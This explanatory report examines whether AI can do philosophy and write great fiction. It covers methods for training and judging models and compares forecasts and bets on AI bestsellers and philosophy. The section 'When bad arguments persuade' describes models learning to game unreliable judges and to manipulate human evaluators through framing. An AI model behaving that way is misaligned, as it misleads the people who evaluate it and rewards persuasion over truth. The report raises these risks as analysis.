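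The reader who said that we know about distant stars from physics also asked why anyone should believe good philosophy is easier to recognise than to write. Mathematical proofs are easier to check than to write because a reader can go through them line by line. But a philosophical theory can fail because of an objection nobody has thought of yet. A philosopher in 1960 could have examined every sentence of a defence of knowledge as justified true belief and found nothing wrong. To see the mistake, the philosopher would have had to invent a counterexample like Gettier's. Once Gettier published his, most philosophers could see that it worked. The ladder may therefore work better for teaching models to find objections than for teaching them to build sound theories.

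Errors could also accumulate over generations of models. Suppose each model's standards have a correlation of 0.9 with those of the model or person that graded it, and that each generation's departures are independent. The correlation with the original philosophers' standards would be about 0.59 after five generations and 0.35 after ten. Some of this drift might be progress, because later models could find things the philosophers had missed, but the philosophers would struggle to tell which changes were improvements.

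Agreement between models would be weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Models used as judges also prefer machine-written text, which could bias them all in the same direction. There may also be no single best way of reasoning for models to learn. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an ideal follower of Kant, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever good they do, might reason exactly as well as an ideal utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce.

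### Choosing methods by their track record

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, described another approach in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Developers would write sets of rules for good reasoning, have models follow them, and measure how well each set does on questions with known answers. They would then apply the most successful rules to questions without known answers.

Shulman takes his example of a rule that works from science. Perhaps half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results, and these studies seem to hold up about as often as they should.

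To see how the proposal might apply to philosophy, suppose developers compare two sets of rules. Under "cases first", a model keeps firm judgements about particular cases and abandons any general principle that conflicts with them. Under "principles first", it adopts the simplest principle that fits most cases and treats the exceptions as errors. Suppose the model then answers 200 questions from physics and forecasting, and gets 65% right under cases first and 75% under principles first. This wouldn't be surprising, since physicists have overturned many firm judgements, such as the belief that heavier objects always fall faster.

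The developers then ask whether a surgeon may kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. The answer is no under Cases first, because the killing is plainly wrong, but yes under Principles first, which starts from the idea that we should save as many lives as possible. If the developers followed the track record, they would have to accept the killing.

Most people would rather doubt the method. In physics, experiments showed that the simple principle was right and the firm judgement was wrong. Ethics has no such experiments, and our judgement about the surgeon may be some of the best evidence we have. A method that works well when measurements can correct it may therefore work badly in ethics.

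Some rules never affect the test score. Suppose the developers add a rule to "principles first" that people not yet born matter as much as people alive today. The new version will get the same score in physics, because the rule never applies there, but it may give very different advice about how much to sacrifice for future generations. No number of physics questions could show which version is better.

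Shulman wants the set of rules to be as small and simple as possible, because a long enough one could contain the answers. Trying many sets also makes it likely that one will score well by luck. If developers tested 1,000 sets that would each get 70% of such questions right in the long run, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 80% on 200 questions. Developers could detect this by retesting the best set on new questions, but the most interesting ones are scarce. Shulman suggests testing whether a method could have predicted quantum mechanics from the data of 1900, but concedes that a model trained on that answer has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible.

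In a discussion on Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the test should include uncheckable questions whose answers we are already confident about. The surgeon case could be one of them, and it would then count against principles first. The commenter who prompted this change still thought something was missing, because we can also ask whether the rules are plausible in themselves. Deciding which answers count as right also takes philosophical judgement, which the method was supposed to improve.

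The proposal is more promising for disputes that mix values with facts. Shulman mentions the old argument that professions should exclude women because women would not want to enter them. If that were true, the ban would be pointless. Better methods for judging facts and spotting inconsistencies would have exposed this flaw quickly. They would help less in the surgeon case, where people can agree on all the facts.

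### Pensatura and what Lean can certify

Developers can also make a system show its reasoning, so that people or other models can attack each part separately. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura to do this. According to Clay, it coordinates many AI tasks to look up sources, develop arguments and raise objections, and it keeps the results so they can be used or challenged in later inquiries.

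An old argument for God's existence is that laws require a lawgiver and nature has laws, so nature has a lawgiver. Pensatura's format would record the two premises and a support claim about how they are meant to support the conclusion, in this case that it follows with certainty. A critic can object to either premise or to the support claim. The obvious objection is to the support claim, because "laws" means commands in the first premise and regularities in the second. The system also keeps rival interpretations of a text and separates what an author argued from later improvements.

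To check the argument in Lean, someone first has to translate it into formal language. If the translator uses the same symbol for both kinds of law, Lean will confirm that the conclusion follows, but if the translator uses two different symbols, the proof will fail. Both results are correct for the formulas Lean checked, but the whole dispute is about which translation to use.

A Lean check also doesn't show whether the premises are true. An argument can pass even if its premises contradict one another, since anything follows from a contradiction. David Manley, a philosopher who helped judge a 2024 contest on automating philosophy, makes a related point in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Philosophers can usually rewrite an argument so that the conclusion follows with certainty, but this requires more doubtful premises. For example,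 in "Most philosophers think Smith lacks knowledge, so he probably does", the premise is safe but the inference is uncertain. Adding the premise that most philosophers are always right about such cases makes the inference certain, but hardly anyone would accept that premise.

A valid argument with likely premises can still leave its conclusion in doubt. If it has five independent premises, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. The conclusion could be true even if a premise is false, so the argument shows only that the conclusion is at least 59% likely. Pensatura includes tools for estimating such probabilities, but someone has to supply the probability of each premise.

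Lean is still very useful, because philosophers make logical mistakes in long arguments, and removing those mistakes lets critics concentrate on the premises. The prototype currently works on philosophical questions about AI research, such as how much authority a laboratory should give a system that helped design its own tests. Clay has asked philosophers to help decide what would count as success. Justin Weinberg, who introduced the post on Daily Nous, doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers.

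### Philosophy as a capital-intensive subject

Clay reports that Pensatura already uses about two billion tokens a day, roughly the length of 15,000 novels, and expects this to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. Strohmaier predicts that such spending will become normal in philosophy, which has traditionally required little more than books, paper and time. He expects much future research to depend on how much computing power someone can buy, which would make the field capital-intensive.

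Strohmaier's argument starts from the way philosophical questions depend on one another. A claim about what exists may rest on a theory of meaning, a theory of knowledge and some physics, and no philosopher can follow every connection. Thousands of AI agents could follow far more of them. Strohmaier thinks current systems are already inventive enough for this work, and that clumsy prose wouldn't matter. More spending should also improve the results, because there is always another counterexample to look for.

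As with a model's drafts of a story, the amount of improvement depends on whether anyone can pick out the good results. Suppose the quality of a model's arguments follows a bell curve, and someone generates 5,000 arguments instead of 50. With a perfect judge, the chosen argument would improve by about 1.4 standard deviations. If the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.2 with quality, it would improve by about 0.3. Strohmaier's case is therefore strongest in technical areas, where software can confirm a counterexample to a formal claim.

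For the rest of philosophy, he expects AI to work out which positions can reach a "rational equilibrium", meaning that their principles and judgements about cases fit together. In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* (2024), Noichl tried an early version of this mapping. His software extracted 6,059 philosophical positions from 1,025 papers about AI and grouped papers that accepted and rejected similar things. Such a map can show philosophers what else a view commits them to, and readers can check it against the papers. But several incompatible positions may each be in equilibrium, and the map won't show which is true.

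### When bad arguments persuade

Training with an unreliable judge can teach a model to exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose 10% of a model's arguments are good, 2% are bad but convincing, and the judge rejects the rest. If the judge gives both the good and the convincing bad arguments a reward of 1, and β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, is 0.1, the trained model's arguments will be about 83% good and 17% bad but convincing. But if the judge scores the convincing bad arguments slightly higher, at 1.2, their share rises to about 60%. The judge's average score also rises, so the training looks successful.

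The computer engineer Wei Dai has raised the concern that AI systems rewarded by human evaluators will become good at exploiting human weaknesses. Philosophy would be especially vulnerable because no experiment or failed program later reveals the error. Journals could face a similar problem if models also referee papers, and according to Weinberg, philosophers have already encountered AI-written referee reports.

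Asking people what they think may not solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines an advanced AI that can predict which of two opposite answers a person will give, depending on how it presents a question. Any wording it chooses then influences the answer, so the AI needs a good account of manipulation before it can ask fairly, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

In *Project ideas*, Finnveden adds that a society with bad enough habits of thought might never correct itself, because people would no longer have the judgement to recognise better ideas. He thinks the danger is greater in subjects like ethics, which have few objective standards. Shulman is more hopeful, because AI can also make it much easier to check claims and expose bad reasoning. He agrees that the outcome depends on whether honest AI advice improves and gains influence faster than AI propaganda does.

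Several entrants in the 2024 contest, which drew 90 essays, looked for safeguards. Oscar Delaney argued that developers should prefer AI that shows careful reasoning to AI that offers wise-sounding intuitions, since intuitions are easy to communicate and hard to justify. Manley also questioned whether people should trust insights that seem deep but come with no visible reasoning. Open reasoning is easier to criticise, but a long, orderly argument can also impress people who haven't found its flaw.

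Another entrant, Gabriel Recchia, proposed building collections of examples to train models to detect errors and misleading statements. This would give philosophy a limited kind of checkable reward. One model could take a sound argument and change the meaning of a word halfway through, or remove a premise that the conclusion needs. A second model would earn a reward for finding the change, and software could check its answer against a record of the flaw's location. The second model might become very good at catching familiar mistakes, but nobody could have planted the flaw that Gettier found, because nobody knew about it until he wrote his paper.

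## Forecasts of human-level writing and philosophy

A forecast of when AI will match the best writers or philosophers needs a resolution criterion, which is the stated condition that decides whether the forecast has come true. For a mathematical problem, the criterion can be a proof that passes a checker. Fiction and most of philosophy have no answer key, so forecasters have to measure something else. For novels they have used sales and the verdict of a panel, and for philosophy they have used journal acceptance and the opinions of philosophy graduates. Two forecasters who agree about what models will be able to do can still give very different dates if they choose different criteria.

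### A bestseller by 2049, or by 2030

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led several surveys of AI researchers on when AI will be able to do various tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, conducted in 2016 with 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Each researcher answered a random selection of the questions. One task was to write a novel or short story "good enough to make it to the New ...". Another was to write a high-school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors".

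The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the essay by 2026 and of the bestseller by 2049. Only 27 people answered the bestseller question, and they were very unsure. Those asked for dates typically gave a 10% chance by 2026 and a 90% chance only by 2066. On average, researchers thought AI would write a bestseller at about the same time as it matched the best students in the Putnam Competition, a hard mathematics contest.

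Later surveys brought the bestseller much closer.

| Year of survey | Year with even odds of an AI bestseller | Time away when asked |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2049 | 33 years |
| 2019 | 2034 | 15 years |
| 2022 | About 2038 | 16 years |
| 2023 | About 2030 | 7 years |

The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for which another team surveyed the 2016 respondents again. That team reworded many questions, so its dates are not strictly comparable with the others. The paper also gives the 2016 forecast as 2059, ten years later than the date in the original paper. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the 2022 figure, and AI Impacts reports the 2023 one. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

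In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with the main results from 2016. The expected dates for 15 tasks had moved later, and writing a bestseller was one of the three whose dates had moved earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, its expected date also moved more than any other task's, by about six years among respondents who were asked for dates.

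### How the question changes the answer

Half of the survey respondents give the year by which a task will have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within a set number of years. The two versions ought to produce the same forecast, but the second usually produces later dates. In 2023, the first version produced a forecast of a 50% chance within 17 years that AI would outperform people at every task, while the second version put the same chance at 34 years. The 2016 survey showed the same effect for a creative task, composing a Top 40 pop song. Respondents asked for a year gave AI a 50% chance of doing this within ten years, while those asked for a probability gave it a 27.5% chance over the same period.

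The published dates combine both versions, and a survey that used only one could easily have produced a different year from the same beliefs. The shift from 2049 to 2030 is therefore more informative than either date.

The word "feasible" also makes the forecasts hard to check. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chooses to. The forecast can come true without any laboratory publishing a novel, and the surveys include no test for whether it has. Even the school essay divided the people who scored the 2016 forecasts in early 2023. Some thought ChatGPT had clearly met the condition, but one disagreed, partly because a history teacher had given two of its essays 9 out of 20 or lower.

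The 2023 respondents also seem to have misjudged which tasks were harder. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that they expected AI to write a bestseller in about seven years, and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, about three years after the survey, while an AI-written bestseller is still unconfirmed.

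### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

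Taken literally, these odds are worth accepting only if you think AI has at least a 91% chance of succeeding. But each man has promised to donate his stake to a charity of his choice even if he wins, so neither has much money riding on the result. They also say the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not any lack of confidence on Marcus's part.

Three of the tasks require work at the level of the best people alive. "With little or no human involvement", AI must write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction", write "Oscar-caliber screenplays" and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. The other seven are easier, and several involve reading or writing:

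- following the plot of a new film
- answering questions about a new novel
- writing obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, without inventing facts
- writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- learning new video games quickly
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

Brundage needs AI to do eight of the ten tasks, so it must do at least one of the three hardest. He could win without AI ever writing a good novel, if it passed the seven easier tests and made Nobel-calibre discoveries. He could also lose even if AI wrote superb novels and screenplays, because it might fail at video games, legal briefs and obituaries. The result will therefore be weak evidence about fiction unless the judges publish a verdict on each task.

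Those judges, whom the two men will choose together, have broad discretion. They are to consider what would be possible at a modest cost per task, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. In the experiment on imitating famous authors, fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost at most $276, so $1 million could pay for more than 3,600 novel-length texts. Someone would then have to find the best one, but a person reading full time for ten weeks might get through only 60. The judges would also have to decide whether having a person choose counts as "little or no human involvement". If it does not, the model will have to be able to identify the best text itself.

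A reader commenting on Marcus's post suggested giving judges unfamiliar books or screenplays and asking which ones AI had written. This would test only whether the work passes as human, which is a much lower standard. Judges could instead read the AI novels alongside recent Pulitzer finalists and rank them all without knowing who wrote them.

Within about a week of the bet, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* had collected 54 forecasts, which together gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Those forecasts came long before the mathematical results of 2026, which make formalising proofs look much easier and raise the question of whether a great theorem counts as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery.

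Marcus also predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters. By April 2025, traders in Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* put the chance that he was wrong at 96%. A separate list of his predictions for 2029, in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, is easier to defend. It includes the claim that there will still be plenty of jobs in which human experts far outclass AI. That could come true even if novelists are not among those experts.

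### Markets on philosophy

On Manifold, people use play money to trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a rough group forecast. In the Manifold market *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, Jacob Pfau asked whether AI would produce philosophical ideas as good as those in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a respected online reference work. Pfau planned to recruit three judges in late 2025, each with a philosophy degree or studying for one. Each judge would read short summaries of four ideas, three from the encyclopedia and one by AI, and rank them by how impressed they would be if a peer had thought of them. The AI would pass if at least two of the three judges did not rank its idea last.

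This is a fairly low bar. If the AI ideas were as impressive as the others, each judge would rank the AI above last 75% of the time, and at least two judges would do so 84% of the time. Pfau could also pick the most promising AI ideas, and it didn't matter if the judges recognised them. But the prompts couldn't contain ideas from the same area of philosophy, and the encyclopedia mostly contains ideas that philosophers have thought worth discussing for years.

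Manifold's prices in late 2025 implied a low chance of passing. An undated price, apparently the earliest of three, was 15%, and by mid-December the market had also shown 19% and 16%. If the comparisons are independent, a 16% chance of passing is consistent with an AI idea losing to any given encyclopedia idea about nine times in ten. Some traders may also have doubted that the test would take place.

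Samuel Richardson sold shares that had been a bet on success and started betting on failure after Pfau clarified how original the ideas had to be. Richardson's view of the models had not changed. Richardson explained in the discussion on Manifold that the first bet had assumed AI only needed to give a plausible explanation of an idea.

A similar-sounding Manifold market, *Will AI create philosophy before 2030?*, stood far higher, at 86% by July 2025. It resolves in favour of AI if more than 30% of polled Manifold users, or a significant part of academia, consider an AI work a novel philosophical theory or way of thinking. The later deadline explains some of the difference, but users of a forecasting site are also much easier to win over than philosophy graduates comparing an idea with established ones.

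A third market, Manifold's *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write*, concerns whether AI will be able to write an original article and get it accepted by a prestigious philosophy journal by then. The probability stood at 49% by April 2025 and 45% by June. In 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article by Simon Goldstein that Claude mostly wrote. The article does not clearly settle the question, because the journal is not among the first 21 on the market's list, and Goldstein supplied the thesis and corrected errors.

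This criterion also depends on what journals allow. If they all banned AI-written papers, a model could write brilliant philosophy and the forecast could still fail. If an author hid a model's role and got a paper accepted, traders would not know. The AI Philosophy Competition, whose results are due in January 2027, avoids both problems because entrants must disclose how they used AI.

### What laboratory leaders and sceptics predicted

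In 2024 Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* quotes Musk's reasoning that the computing hardware available for AI was growing about tenfold every nine months, alongside many software breakthroughs. Marcus disagreed and offered a bet, which the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise to $10 million.

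Read literally, Musk's prediction covers the best living novelist and the best living philosopher. More hardware lets a model train on more text and write more drafts, but this helps fiction only if the model can identify which drafts are good. The deadline passed before the major mathematical results of 2026, and the 2025 evidence on fiction and philosophy doesn't come close to supporting so broad a claim.

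Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more specific about writing. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he described a powerful AI that could prove unsolved theorems and "write extremely good novels", and thought it might arrive as early as 2026. He didn't argue for the date because the essay was about what would happen afterwards. The prediction about theorems came true in 2026, but the one about novels remains unproven because experiments with expert readers have used excerpts and short pieces rather than whole books. "Extremely good" is also vague, so readers could disagree about whether a particular novel qualifies.

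*My AI Predictions for 2027* takes the opposite view, that AI will get better at mediocrity but will not write good books or well-respected articles. It predicts that AI won't write clever prose "except by accident". This exception makes the forecast hard to refute, because a sceptic can call any single success an accident. A fairer test would set a success rate in advance, such as experts admiring at least one in ten of a model's stories, without anyone selecting the stories first.

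The novelist Mark Lawrence predicted in 2025 that humans would win every comparison at 20,000 words. His prediction is easier to test than Ted Chiang's claim that AI is not going to make art. Chiang's claim has no date, and it depends on who makes the choices in a work, so a better model would not necessarily refute it. Dan Kaufman's view of philosophy as the expression of a person's outlook is similar. Chiang and Kaufman could both consistently keep their views even if AI won every blind comparison.

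Philosophers who are more hopeful about AI also tend to avoid dates. The 60% estimate from Bentham's Bulldog, for example, concerns only whether AI could in principle get important moral questions right, so someone could accept it and still expect no such system this century.

### One novel, two verdicts

A single book could make the surveys' forecast true and count against Brundage in the bet. Suppose a model writes a thriller in 2027 with almost no human help. A million people see an advertisement for it, and 1% of them buy it in the first week. If 8,000 sales are enough to reach the bestseller list that week, its 10,000 sales put it there, and the researchers who expected an AI bestseller by 2030 are right.

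If the five judges for the bet were ordinary people from the same million, each with the same 1% chance of being enthusiastic about the book, the chance of winning over at least three would be about one in 100,000. A book can become a bestseller by pleasing a small share of a large public, however many people dislike it, but the bet requires it to please most of a small panel.

Real judges' tastes would also differ from the public's, as the MFA-trained readers' did when they rejected prompted AI excerpts that general readers slightly preferred. If the panel found *The Locked Piano* gripping but formulaic, it would conclude that the book was not Pulitzer-calibre, however many copies it had sold.

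Conversely, a model might write a slow, strange novel that four of the five judges consider equal to a Pulitzer winner but that sells 600 copies. The novel would count in Brundage's favour but wouldn't show that AI can write a bestseller.

Sales also depend on more than the text. If a celebrity's name were on the cover of *The Locked Piano*, the book might reach the list however it was written. If the publisher disclosed that AI had written it, shops might refuse to stock it. The survey questions are only about whether the writing is "good enough", but a book's place on the bestseller list doesn't show how much of its sales came from the writing and how much from publicity.

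### Does the record of underestimation carry over?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

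Other reviews have found forecasters doing better, so forecasts about fiction and philosophy are not necessarily too slow. Epoch AI, a research group, compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked at how the 2016 survey's 32 milestones had fared after six years and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right", though AI had improved faster than expected at producing text and code and more slowly at games and robotics.

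These reviews mostly cover easily measured results, such as test scores and completed tasks. That may bias the record towards fast progress, because developers can train models directly on tasks that software can score. If the argument for a lasting gap in philosophy is right, the forecasts people can check most easily are also the ones AI is most likely to beat.

The 2023 survey shows that a correction based on one kind of task can fail badly on another. Respondents expected a famous mathematical problem to be solved in 27 years, and it took about three, so their forecast was nine times too long. Dividing their seven-year forecast for a bestseller by nine gives about nine months, or the summer of 2024. The leading models then included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and expert readers clearly rejected the excerpts these models wrote when prompted. General readers were kinder, so a laboratory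 might conceivably have used the models to produce a commercial hit, but that is far from matching the best human fiction.

The record is more relevant to ordinary writing. Models were writing good school essays well before 2026, and the 2025 experiment in which fine-tuned models beat trained writers on single pages would probably have surprised most of the researchers surveyed in 2016. A forecast that puts the first competent AI thriller in the 2040s is probably too late. There have been too few clear forecasts of novels that rank with the best, or of philosophy that changes what experts think, to tell whether people usually expect them too late or too early.

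### The forecasts compared

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Resolution criterion | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Even odds of a good school history essay by 2026 | High grades, and passes plagiarism detectors | Met early, though scorers disagreed in 2023 |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Even odds of a bestseller by 2049 | A leading laboratory could do it within a year | Unconfirmed; the survey set no test |
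| AI researchers | 2023 | Even odds of a bestseller by about 2030 | Same as in 2016 | Unconfirmed |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Even odds of solving a famous mathematical problem by 2050 | A solution without further human input | Met in 2026, going by the Riemann hypothesis |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | None stated | Deadline passed; not met for fiction or philosophy on the available evidence |
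| Dario Amodei | October 2024 | AI that proves unsolved theorems and writes extremely good novels, possibly by 2026 | None stated | Theorems met; novels unproven |
| Miles Brundage, against Gary Marcus | December 2024 | AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Verdict of an agreed panel | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Traders in Jacob Pfau's market | By mid-December 2025 | 16% to 19% chance of encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026 | Two of three judges do not rank the AI idea last | Trading was due to close in January 2026 |
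| Traders on AI-created philosophy | By July 2025 | 86% chance of a novel AI philosophy before 2030 | Over 30% of polled users, or a significant part of academia, agree | Deadline at the end of 2029 |
| Traders on philosophy journals | By June 2025 | 45% chance of an accepted AI article by the end of 2028 | Acceptance by a listed journal | Goldstein's article probably doesn't count |
| Mark Lawrence | 2025 | Humans win every comparison at 20,000 words | Readers' preferences | No direct test; the AlphaPolis winner is weak evidence against it |
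| *My AI Predictions for 2027* | Undated | No good books or clever prose from AI, except by accident | None stated | Open until the end of 2027 |
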